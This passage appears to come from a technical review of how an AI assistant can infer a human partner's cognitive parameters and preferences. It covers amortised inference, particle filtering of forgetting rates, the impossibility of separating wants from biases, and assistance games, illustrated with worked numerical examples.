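The researchers consider these differences reasonable in size, but some of them may be noise. Users qualified with as few as 15 searches of each kind. Even if the researchers could have observed directly whether a user recalled the menu, an estimate from 30 searches would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, which is close to the standard deviation of about nine across the five estimates. With so little data per person, partial pooling would probably have moved all five closer to the population's values.

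A valid model with badly chosen parameters looks just like a bad model. Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues warn in *Parameter inference for computational cognitive models with approximate bayesian computation* that weak fitting methods can lead researchers to reject a valid model too early.

### Doing the work in advance

The menu analyses were still far too slow to run while Tom waits to book a flight. Amortised inference does the slow computation before he arrives. The developer draws many values of θ from the prior, simulates behaviour with each, and trains a neural network to estimate the posterior over θ from the behaviour. Once trained, the network returns a posterior for a new person almost instantly.

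However, an ordinary network of this kind works for only one model. If the developer adds a parameter or wants to know whether tiredness affects caution, they have to start the training again. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single network for many related models. These models all describe a quick decision as noisy evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. Their parameters include how fast a person gathers evidence, how much they require before answering, and how long they need for everything else, such as pressing the key. The models predict how long someone takes as well as what they choose.

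During training, CogFormer also receives a description of which parameters are free and which circumstances may affect them, so it can handle a new combination without retraining. Huang and colleagues compared it with specialised networks, each trained on a single model. For each model family, five of these networks were trained on as many simulations in total as CogFormer. The version of CogFormer that covers all three families had a typical error between about 4% and 17% larger than theirs. It estimated single parameters well but was less good at working out which combinations of values go together. That could matter when modelling a partner, because someone who gathers evidence slowly and someone who demands a lot of it can take equally long to answer.

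Its successor, CogFormerV2 (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026, *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*), took about a day to train on one graphics processor and covers more than 14.6 billion model configurations. But these are all variants of the same three families of decision model, none of which covers planning a trip or searching a menu. On the benchmark models, its typical error was 9% to 17% larger than that of the specialised networks. Its posteriors were well calibrated in tests on 1,000 random configurations, so that, for example, about 80% of the true values fell inside the 80% intervals.

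These tests used people simulated with the model. Huang and colleagues also applied the network to data from 72 people judging whether statements were true, 149 people naming the ink colours of words, and 12 people judging orientations. The fitted models broadly reproduced the choices and response times, with average response-time errors of 15 to 110 milliseconds. But the comparison used the same data as the fit, so it doesn't measure how well the network would predict a person's next decision.

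A person who doesn't fit the model is a bigger problem. The network will still return a posterior for someone like user S8, who examined the menu unusually carefully, and that posterior may look as precise as anyone else's. Huang and colleagues recommend separate checks for this kind of misfit. They also note that when a network can't recover a parameter, it is hard to tell whether the data lack the information or the network has discarded it.

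CogFormerV2 has two other limitations that matter for a machine partner. It assumes that a person's parameters stay constant during the task, and it doesn't yet estimate a population and its members together. A developer can get some of the benefit of partial pooling by drawing the simulated people from a realistic population, but the network won't update its estimate of that population as real users arrive.

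### Inferring a forgetting rate while the person acts

An assistant that works alongside someone has to update its estimate of the person's parameters after every action. It may also need to track things that change from moment to moment, such as what the person remembers. *More Than Irrational* does both for a simulated user with an unreliable memory.

The user moves through a T-shaped maze and sees only the squares next to it. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the same object marks the correct arm at the top. The user earns a reward for reaching the correct arm, with a larger reward for getting there faster, and nothing for reaching the wrong one. It therefore has to look into the room, remember the object, walk up the hallway and turn toward the matching object.

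The parameter θ is the forgetting rate. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of turning into a blank. The user then works out where the goal is likely to be from whatever remains in its memory, and mostly takes the action that is best given that belief. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a separate policy for each of 11 forgetting rates from 0 to 1, and each policy takes its own forgetting into account:

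| Forgetting rate | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and goes straight to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | Stays to look at the object several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Sets off, forgets, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Skips the room and guesses |

Looking repeatedly makes sense if the user has a 0.4 chance of forgetting each sighting at every step. A single sighting then survives three steps with probability 0.6³ = 0.22. If the user looks on four successive steps, the chance of still remembering at least one sighting three steps after the last look is about 0.40. An observer who assumed the user had perfect memory would think the extra looks were pointless.

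The assistant watches what the user sees and does, and has to infer both θ and the contents of the user's memory. An exact calculation would have to consider every way the memory could have decayed, and the number of possibilities explodes as the steps add up. The paper uses a nested particle filter instead. The filter keeps a list of candidate forgetting rates and, for each candidate, a collection of imagined memories. Both the candidates and the memories carry weights, which represent how probable they are. After each action by the user, the filter does the following:

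1. It adds the latest observation to every imagined memory, and then blanks out sightings at random at that candidate's forgetting rate.
2. It works out what a user with each memory would believe about the goal.
3. It looks up how probable the user's actual action would be, given that belief and that forgetting rate.
4. It multiplies each memory's weight by this probability, and each candidate's weight by the average probability across its memories.
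5. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose there are only two equally likely candidates, 0 and 0.7. The user has seen the ball, taken one step up the hallway, and now turns back. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a user who remembers the ball turns back 2% of the time and one who has forgotten it turns back 80% of the time. For the candidate with perfect memory, every imagined memory still contains the ball, so the probability of turning back is 0.02. For the forgetful candidate, about 70% of the memories have lost the ball, so the probability is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.57.

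That single action raises the probability of the forgetful candidate from 50% to about 97%. Within that candidate, the share of memories without the ball rises from 70% to about 99%. The assistant now has good evidence that the user is forgetful in general and, separately, that the user doesn't remember the ball at the moment. It can infer from the second conclusion that a reminder would help now.

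The researchers simulated users at all 11 forgetting rates and repeated this five times. The error, measured as the distance between the true rate and the average of the posterior, fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78, compared with the error after the first step. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze, and the final error was below 0.01. For one user with a rate of 0.4, the filter's estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because the two rates often lead to the same actions. When users acted much more randomly, the estimates improved more slowly and ended up less accurate.

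The researchers then built an assistant that could see the whole maze and use the filter's estimates. At each step it could stay silent with no penalty, remind the user of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or recommend an action for a larger one. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the user reached the goal. It rarely intervened with users whose forgetting rate was 0.3 or lower. At rates from 0.4 to 0.8, it gave many more reminders and some direct advice, usually just before the turn at the top. At rates of 0.9 and above, it relied more on direct advice, since those users would forget a reminder almost immediately.

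This demonstrates well why it helps to know the cause of a mistake as well as how often mistakes happen, but it is weak evidence about people because all the users were simulated. The filter had the true form of their memory, the true rules of the maze and a list of candidates that always included the right answer. It also had the user's goal, so it did not have to account for someone going back to the room for enjoyment. The simulated users always believed a reminder and followed advice whenever they were uncertain enough, which real people may not do. The paper says that its memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. The results also show how the assistant distributed its help, but not how much better the users did than they would have if everyone had received the same help.

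### Do parameters carry over to another task?

A forgetting rate would be of little use if it predicted behaviour in only one maze. The partial-pooling formula gives a rough idea of how well a measurement in one task predicts behaviour in another. If both scores are expressed in standard deviations from the average, the correlation between the tasks replaces reliability in the formula. The average correlation among behavioural measures of risk attitude in the meta-analysis was 0.20. So someone who scores one standard deviation above average on one task should score about 0.2 standard deviations above average on another, and using the first score would reduce the squared error of the prediction by only 4%.

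Transfer should work better between tasks that resemble each other more closely. In *Individuality transfer*, Higashi (2025) trained neural networks to apply what they learned about a person in one version of a task to another version. In the first experiment, 81 people played a game with two left-or-right choices per round in one version and three in the other. Each choice led to one of two situations, with odds that changed over time, and the last choice led to a reward or nothing.

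An encoder turns a person's choices in one version into two numbers, a decoder turns these into the settings of a small network, and that network predicts the person's choices in the other version. Higashi trained the encoder and decoder on 80 people who had played both versions, then predicted the remaining person's choices in one version from their play in the other, and repeated this with each person left out in turn.

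The method predicted choices better than Q-learning, a standard model in which people gradually learn the value of each action from its rewards. Higashi fitted the Q-learning parameters to each person in one version of the game and used them unchanged in the other. When the new networks played the game themselves, how often they chose the more rewarding action in the final step correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with how often the people they imitated did.

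The comparison with Q-learning doesn't show how much the individual numbers contribute. A similar network trained on everyone, ignoring individual differences, had already predicted choices better than Q-learning with average parameters, so part of the advantage probably comes from a more flexible model. Higashi tested the numbers more convincingly by predicting one person's choices with another person's two numbers. The predictions got worse the further apart the two people's numbers were.

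The two numbers also seem to capture something like θ. When Higashi gave the encoder the choices of 1,000 simulated Q-learners, the numbers varied systematically with the learners' learning rates and with how consistently they chose. But neither number corresponds to a single parameter, so the two wouldn't be enough for an assistant to decide whether to explain something again or more slowly.

In the second experiment, 60 people identified blurry digits that were easy or difficult to read, with instructions to be either fast or accurate. Higashi's method worked for all 12 transfers between these four conditions, and reproduced some personal quirks, such as one participant's trouble with sixes and sevens. The baseline was a network trained only on the same person's answers in the original condition. This made the test demanding in one way, because the baseline was fitted to that person, but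 it had no data from the new condition, while Higashi's method was trained on data from 59 other people there.

eLife published the final version of Higashi's *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* with the reviewers' comments. The reviewers mainly objected that the first draft claimed transfer between tasks when it had tested only variants of the same task. One asked how performance on a test of attention could possibly predict performance on a test of memory for faces. Another wanted a comparison with the same network trained directly on the new condition without the numbers describing each person, which would have shown most clearly what those numbers add.

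In response, Higashi changed the claim to one of transfer "across task conditions" and added the test with other people's numbers and the rival network trained on the person's original condition. Two of the three reviewers were then fully satisfied, and the third was mostly satisfied. In its assessment of the revised paper, the journal called the methods solid but still suggested comparisons with other baselines.

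Higashi expects transfer to fail when two tasks draw on completely different mental abilities. The method also seems to need people similar to the new person in its training group. Both conditions are hard for a travel assistant to meet. To predict Tom's pension decisions from his flights, it would need records of many people who had made both kinds of decision, including some like Tom.

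## Can what a partner wants be told apart from what a partner can do?

Even with such records, an assistant could predict Tom's pension decisions without knowing which of them were mistakes. A simpler example is a chess player who takes a pawn and so lets her opponent force checkmate three moves later. She may want to win but see only two moves ahead, or she may see the checkmate coming and want to lose, perhaps because her opponent is her six-year-old son. The move is the same in both cases, but a coaching program should warn her only in the first.

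Watching more of a chess player's games helps show whether she wants to win or lose. If she wants to win, she will take a checkmate that is one move away, and if she wants to lose, she will avoid it. But if she wants to lose and has the rules backwards, so that she thinks a player loses by giving checkmate, she will play exactly like an equally short-sighted player who wants to win. No number of games would distinguish the two. Her moves depend on both what she wants and how she decides, so we can't determine either from her moves alone.

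### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a proof. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. R represents what the person wants, and p includes all their limits, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs that satisfy

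p(R) = π

The observer also knows the environment and what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer can't help.

Any reward function at all fits the policy, because there is always a planner that ignores rewards and produces π regardless. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To do exactly what they do (1 point for each action in π, 0 for any other) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
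| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly what they do (−1 for each action in π, 0 for any other) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows π whatever the rewards are |

All three accounts predict every move the chess player makes. But in the first she never makes a mistake, in the second every move is a mistake, and in the third she doesn't care about any outcome.

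These explanations look contrived, and the usual remedy for contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying p to R. That takes one short instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
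2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three contrived pairs with another short instruction, such as "give 1 point for whatever π does".
3. Therefore, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the contrived ones.

Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 1,000,000 bits and each instruction takes 100 bits. Every pair that fits the policy then takes at least 999,900 bits, while the contrived pairs take at most 1,000,100. The true explanation can therefore be at most 200 bits simpler than the contrived pairs.

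The argument depends on the second step. Even if a person's real wants and biases are the most compact description of the person's behaviour, this gives them no advantage over the contrived pairs. The shortest program for the policy will use that description too, and the contrived pairs can be built using it.

So simplicity gives little or no reason to prefer the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that it favours the contrived pairs, because the true pair would have to record a great deal that the policy doesn't, such as how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. They point out that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and can change after hearing an argument. Their claim that simplicity favours the contrived pairs is a conjecture, and the case for it is informal. But they prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives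 a pair that fits equally well and is about as simple, so even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish what Tom wants from its exact opposite.

The proof has one loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language that expresses the true pair in a single symbol. The result holds only for languages whose basic instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

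People still infer each other's preferences every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, and that a machine needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. A general model of a person provides them through its shared structure. For example, assuming that everyone tends to choose what is better for them rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations from the start. But several explanations may still fit within that structure, and the structure itself may be wrong.

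### Four reasons to refuse a gamble

Risk attitude shows how much ambiguity can remain. Consider again the coin toss that pays $130 on heads and costs $100 on tails. A person might refuse it for any of these reasons:

- **Curved utility:** they have $200 left for the month and value money by its logarithm.
- **Loss aversion:** a lost dollar counts 1.5 times as much as a gained one.
- **Distorted probabilities:** they give winning a weight of 0.35 and losing a weight of 0.5.
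- **False belief:** they think the coin lands heads only 40% of the time.

Three further offers tell these people apart, if each has only one of the four reasons and makes no errors:

| Reason | Same toss, but tails wins | $100 for sure, or $230 on heads and nothing on tails | Win $1.30 on heads, lose $1 on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | Refuses | Takes the $100 | Accepts |
| Loss aversion | Refuses | Takes the toss | Refuses |
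| Distorted probabilities | Refuses | Takes the $100 | Refuses |
| False belief | Accepts | Takes the $100 | Refuses |

Swapping the sides matters only to the person with the false belief, who now believes the chance of winning is 60%. Adding $100 to every outcome removes the loss, so loss aversion no longer affects the choice. Shrinking the stakes to a dollar makes the curve in utility almost irrelevant, since winning or losing a dollar makes little difference to someone with $200.

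A machine can separate a person's beliefs from their tastes by offering a choice between $50 if a coin lands heads and $50 if it lands tails. The prizes are identical, so the person will pick the side they think is more likely, however much they enjoy money. To measure the belief, the machine can replace the bet on tails with a wheel that pays $50 with a known chance, and adjust that chance until the person doesn't mind which bet they get. If this happens at 40%, they think the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads.

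Each of these tests depends on an assumption. A person who already counts the $100 as theirs will see the toss for $230 as a possible loss, and will still refuse it out of loss aversion. A person who dislikes vague odds may prefer the wheel to the coin even when they think the chances are the same. People also make errors and may have all four reasons at once, so a machine would need to see many choices to estimate the strength of each reason.

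When a machine chooses each question based on earlier answers, people may also be able to get better offers later by answering falsely. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) studies how many questions a machine needs if it must keep honest answers in the person's interest, and gives a method for learning the beliefs of someone who maximises expected utility.

When choices unfold over time, a person's patience is also unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even a complete policy doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future together. Knowing one of them makes the others easier to find. For instance, a researcher can assume that a server in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, then estimate the server's beliefs, with some restrictions on their form.

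### What wrong assumptions cost

People who plan inconsistently are easy to misread. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and who discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + k·t. Suppose k is 1, and a walker values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 16. From home, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five, so the doughnut is worth 2.5 to her and the meal 2.7, and she sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal, now two steps away, only 5.3, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route that avoids the shop.

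Evans and colleagues tested their model on three outings by an imaginary walker, who ate doughnuts on two of them and took a long route to the café on the other. A model that allows only random errors infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Their model treats the detour as a sign of temptation and gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% agreed. Both figures are close to 50%, and the comparison shows only that the model's inferences resemble people's judgments, because an imaginary walker has no real preference to check them against.

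*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a machine could learn people's biases from data without assuming any particular one, using twelve kinds of simulated walkers on small grids. Some walkers were short-sighted or gave in to temptation, and others misjudged probabilities. Overconfident walkers underestimated the chance of slipping and took short, dangerous paths, while underconfident ones took long detours, so false beliefs made them look bold or cautious. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it acted on the wants it had inferred.

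The average share of the reward earned was 67% when every walker was assumed to be optimal and 80% when walkers were assumed to be noisily rational. It was 86% with a neural network that learned the biases, starting from optimal planning, and 90% when the network was first trained on the walkers' behavior in tasks where their goals were known.

However, a neural network only approximates planning, and this cost more than the flexibility was worth. The results for the optimal walker also show how little good predictions can reveal about wants:

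| Method | Correct predictions on new grids | Share of reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Learns biases, starting from optimal planning | 64% | 89% |
| Learns biases with no starting assumption | 72% | 3% |
| Assumes near-optimal planning and computes it exactly | 26% | 98% |

The method that best predicted the walker's actions learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted. The impossibility argument would lead one to expect this, because the method made no assumptions about rationality. The exact method's low accuracy is a less serious flaw than it seems, because several actions were often equally good and it had no basis for predicting which one the walker would pick.

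Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined which errors in a model of a person do the most damage when a machine has unlimited data. If the machine assumes that people are optimal, no departure from that assumption is safe. If it assumes noisy rationality, it will still identify the best course of action for anyone whose most frequent choice in every situation is the best one, whatever pattern their errors follow. A wrong value of β does no harm either. But Tom doesn't meet this condition, because he never notices the train to the neighbouring airport and so his usual choice isn't his best one.

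Errors about patience and beliefs are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even the smallest error in the assumed discount rate can lead to inferred wants that are almost unrelated to the true ones. Suppose a machine assumes that Tom values a point one step from now at 0.99 points today. If entering an airport lounge gave him 990 points and leaving it a step later cost him 1,000, the machine would calculate the visit's value as 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so it can't distinguish these payoffs from Tom not caring about the lounge. But if his true rate is 0.98, the same payoffs make a visit worth 990 − 980 = 10 points. If the payoffs were a thousand times larger, the error would be too.

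The same holds for errors about what results a person expects from their actions. This is a serious problem for a general model of a person, because people's expectations can be out of date. Tom, for example, may be planning around a security queue that no longer exists.

These are worst cases, though, and the lounge payoffs are absurd. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too.

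Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found a worst case, in which a tiny change to a person's behaviour, placed at exactly the actions the machine has observed, leads to a huge error about what the person wants. But under one further condition, they proved that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × mismatch between the real and assumed behaviour

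Here θ contains only the reward parameters, and the mismatch is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks as θ varies. The condition is that c is above zero, which roughly means that as an option becomes more rewarding, the person never starts to favour it and then turns away. If so, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

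To test this with people, Hong and colleagues had ten players land a simulated spacecraft. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed early. The researchers inferred where the players were trying to land, and their error shrank as they changed their model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of the real players. But they pooled all ten players into one imitation, and they had to infer only one number, the site's position.

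Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it leaves its main condition largely unexamined. The objection is fair, since Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. Still, a general model with a few parameters in sensible ranges is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting than to one in which any reward function is possible. For such a model, describing human behaviour more accurately will probably improve the estimates of what people want, if the data can separate the parameters.

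### What would settle the matter?

The most direct reply is to take the structure from psychology, as Evans and colleagues did. The machine can then draw conclusions from a few actions, and a known bias can even make a person's wants easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, which reveals nothing about what they want. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger reward, but the machine can learn from this only if it knows the person is an optimist. Computational rationality offers a more general structure, though Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it is enough. Many biases might be sensible in the environments where humans evolved, but using that to infer wants would be extremely hard in practice, and it assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

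Observing a person in varied tasks helps to distinguish specific explanations, as with the four gamblers. This works best if it is obvious what the person wants in some of the tasks. It also requires that they decide the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have separate rules of thumb for each kind of problem. People also learn as they go, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour treated the person's policy as fixed.

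Passive observation may not provide the variety a machine needs. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a biased user who behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled environment. A machine that can change the environment, for example by making new offers, is more likely to tell such users apart than one that only watches.

Another option is to ask one or two well-chosen questions, which can settle what no number of comparisons can. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which each answer from a chatbot has an average value r and a spread s. Multiplying every r and s by ten leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine r and s. The paper proves that also judging each answer against two fixed standards solves this. Suppose an answer counts as acceptable above 0 and good above 1, and people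 call it acceptable 84% of the time and good 50%. If values follow a bell curve, r and s are both 1.

Asking people what they want relies on them knowing it and saying so. What Tom says is part of his behaviour, so the impossibility argument covers his answers too. They are better evidence than his bookings only if the machine assumes that he is usually truthful and understands the question. That assumption is reasonable for questions about next week's flight but less safe for questions about broad values, where even the order of the questions can change people's answers, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out.

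Corrections have a different advantage in that they are less likely to reflect a limited search. When Tom cancels a booking and picks another, he is comparing two itineraries, which takes less planning than searching for one himself. But his correction can still reflect a false belief. If he expects a long security queue that no longer exists, he will reject a good connection, and an assistant that treats every correction as a preference will wrongly infer that he dislikes the connection itself.

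Finally, the machine can keep several explanations and look for an action that works under all of them, without having to find the true one. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, earlier research has shown that some predictions about new circumstances are the same whichever explanation is right. But the list of explanations has to be limited. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if every reward function remains possible, then for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it suffers at least half the maximum possible loss. With two options and two opposite accounts of which one Tom wants, for example, the machine can do no better than toss a coin.

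The prospects are much better with a short list of possible causes. If Tom refuses the tight connection because he dreads airport hotels or has a bad knee, the late flight is 10 points better for him, but if he has a false belief about the odds, the tight connection is 11 points better. The assistant can show him how often passengers make the connection and let him choose, instead of guessing the cause. Assuming he trusts the figures, he will change his mind only if the false belief put him off.

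## How should a machine act on an uncertain model of its partner?

The assistant could show Tom how often passengers make the connection, which would take a little of his time but might lead him to a better choice. It could instead book the late flight straight away, or wait to see what Tom books himself. To choose well, it has to weigh the drawbacks of each action against what the action would achieve and what it would reveal about Tom.

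### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. In each round, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose an action, and the two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the machine's. The person knows the reward parameters θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ.

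Because the reward is the same for both players, the machine gains by learning what the person wants, and the person gains by teaching it. The machine tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If it infers from someone's morning routine that they want coffee, it makes coffee for them and doesn't try to get a cup for itself.

Games in which players know different things are usually extremely hard to solve, since each player must consider everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game therefore reduces to a partially observable decision problem with a single decision-maker, whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). The machine can act optimally without the rest of the history, using only the current state and its belief b, the probability it gives to each θ.

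The value of a belief is then

V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

The formula omits the state s for brevity. R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, o is what the machine observes next, b′ is its belief after that observation, and γ is the weight on later rewards.

Asking, waiting and testing are ordinary actions in this formula, so developers don't need a separate rule for when the machine should do each. A question has a negative immediate reward because it takes the partner's time, but the answer may improve later decisions. Waiting also takes time, but it lets the partner reveal something by acting. A test is an action the machine takes partly to see the response. A coffee-making robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under guidance even if the result is undrinkable.

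In the original game, θ covers only what the person wants. But developers can add the person's capacities and experience to the hidden state, as in the assistant for forgetful users in the T-shaped maze.

### What a question is worth

In the earlier example, an assistant chooses between 50 points for sure and a 50% chance of 130. Gambling leaves a cautious partner 17.5 points worse off, and taking the sure 50 points leaves a risk-neutral one 15 points worse off. If p is the probability that the partner is cautious, the expected loss is 17.5 · p for the gamble and 15 · (1 − p) for the sure 50 points. The two losses are equal at p = 15 / 32.5 = 0.46, so the assistant should gamble only if p is lower than that. If the partner is equally likely to be cautious or risk-neutral, the assistant takes the 50 points, with an expected loss of 7.5.

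Suppose the machine can first offer the partner a practice choice between 40 points for sure and a 50% chance of 100. As before, a cautious partner takes the 40 points 82% of the time and a risk-neutral one 27% of the time.

| Partner's choice | Probability of "cautious" afterwards | What the assistant then does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 40 points | 0.75 | Takes the 50 points | 3.7 |
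| Gambles | 0.20 | Gambles | 3.5 |

Asking the question reduces the average loss from 7.5 points to about 3.6, so it is worth asking as long as the partner's time and trouble amount to less than 3.9 points.

Another question of the same kind is worth far less. If the partner gambled, it is worth nothing, because the assistant would gamble whatever the new answer was. If the partner took the 40 points, it is worth about 0.3 points. The answer would still make the assistant's estimate more accurate, but that helps only when it might change a decision. A machine that keeps asking until it is nearly certain about θ will waste its partner's time.

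The assistant could also ask the partner to make the real decision. If partners make errors at the same rate per point, the expected loss is about 2.7, which is lower than the loss from inferring the answer from a practice choice. So a model of the partner is most useful when the partner isn't available or there are too many decisions to ask about.

### Best estimate, average or worst case

When the assistant can't ask any more, it still has to turn its probabilities into an action. It could act as if the most probable description of its partner were true. It could average the results of each option over all the descriptions, weighted by their probabilities. Or it could choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss among all the partners it considers plausible. The table gives the choice and expected loss under each rule:

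| Probability that the partner is cautious | Best estimate | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Gamble, 1.75 | Gamble, 1.75 | Sure payment, 13.5 |
| 0.48 | Gamble, 8.4 | Sure payment, 7.8 | Sure payment, 7.8 |
| 0.75 | Sure payment, 3.75 | Sure payment, 3.75 | Sure payment, 3.75 |

Acting on the best estimate works well here because the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. It can work very badly when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that Tom has no nut allergy, and that a dish with nuts is 2 points better for him if he has none but 500 points worse if he does. An assistant that acts on its best estimate will order the dish with nuts, even though the expected result is a loss of about 23 points (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 500).

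Averaging gives the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are right, but the machine has to average the rewards, not the parameters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once a machine can learn nothing more, it should maximise the mean reward. In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. If all values of θ between 0 and 1/3 are equally likely, the machine can act as if θ were 1/6. Averaging the parameter works here because the rewards are linear in θ. It fails in the gambling example, where using the average exponent led to the worse decision.

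The worst-case rule doesn't need accurate probabilities, which helps if the model of the partner might be wrong. But with a 10% chance of a cautious partner, it gives up 13.5 points instead of 1.75. It also depends heavily on which types of partner count as plausible. If the assistant ignored any type with a probability below 15%, it would switch to gambling. Averaging is better for most decisions, perhaps with a short list of things, such as ordering nuts, that the assistant never does without asking.

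### Partners who teach

These calculations assume that the partner behaves the same whether or not the machine is watching. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on scaling up assistance games, credits Fern and colleagues with introducing these games. They modelled the person as part of the environment, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person as a second player, who may act differently because the machine is learning.

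In the paperclip example, the person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.49 to the person and a staple is worth 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But after seeing two staples the machine would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while after seeing one of each it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items and gains her 4.1 on the machine's.

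A machine that treats her choice as an ordinary one would misread people like her, because some people who make one of each do prefer staples or paperclips. It also matters how consistent the machine expects people to be. In simulations of a robot learning from demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. The robot learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many different wants led to the same demonstration, so the teacher could not signal which was right.

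*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster way to solve these games. The original method has to consider every rule the person could use to choose an action based on what they want. With four possible recipes and four possible actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules, and combining them with the machine's four actions gives 1,024 possibilities at each step. The new method works out how the person would respond to each of the machine's plans, so it only has to consider the machine's four actions. In a kitchen game with three recipes and two ingredients, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.1. The new method also works for noisy-rational partners, whereas the original assumed that people make no mistakes.

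In the kitchen game, a person and a robot prepare a meal together, and only the person knows which meal. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, and a soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, each player prepares one portion or waits. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting makes no progress on the meal, but preparing bread would have fit either recipe. When the person waits, the robot infers that someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, so it starts on the sandwich.

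Malik and colleagues then simulated people who did or didn't teach in this way, and who did or didn't make random errors. They paired each with robots that expected each kind of person. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pairs made the right meal this often:

| Simulated person | Robot expects teaching, no errors | Robot expects teaching, some errors | Robot expects no teaching, no errors | Robot expects no teaching, some errors |
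|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, some errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, some errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The right model of the person often helped surprisingly little. Three of the four robots did about equally well with people who taught, and in the third row a robot with the wrong model did slightly better than the one with the right model, probably by chance. The right model clearly helped only with people who made errors and didn't teach, raising success from around 38% to 48%. The person's own behaviour mattered much more, so at least in this small game, a machine would gain more from a partner who teaches than from a more accurate model of one who doesn't.

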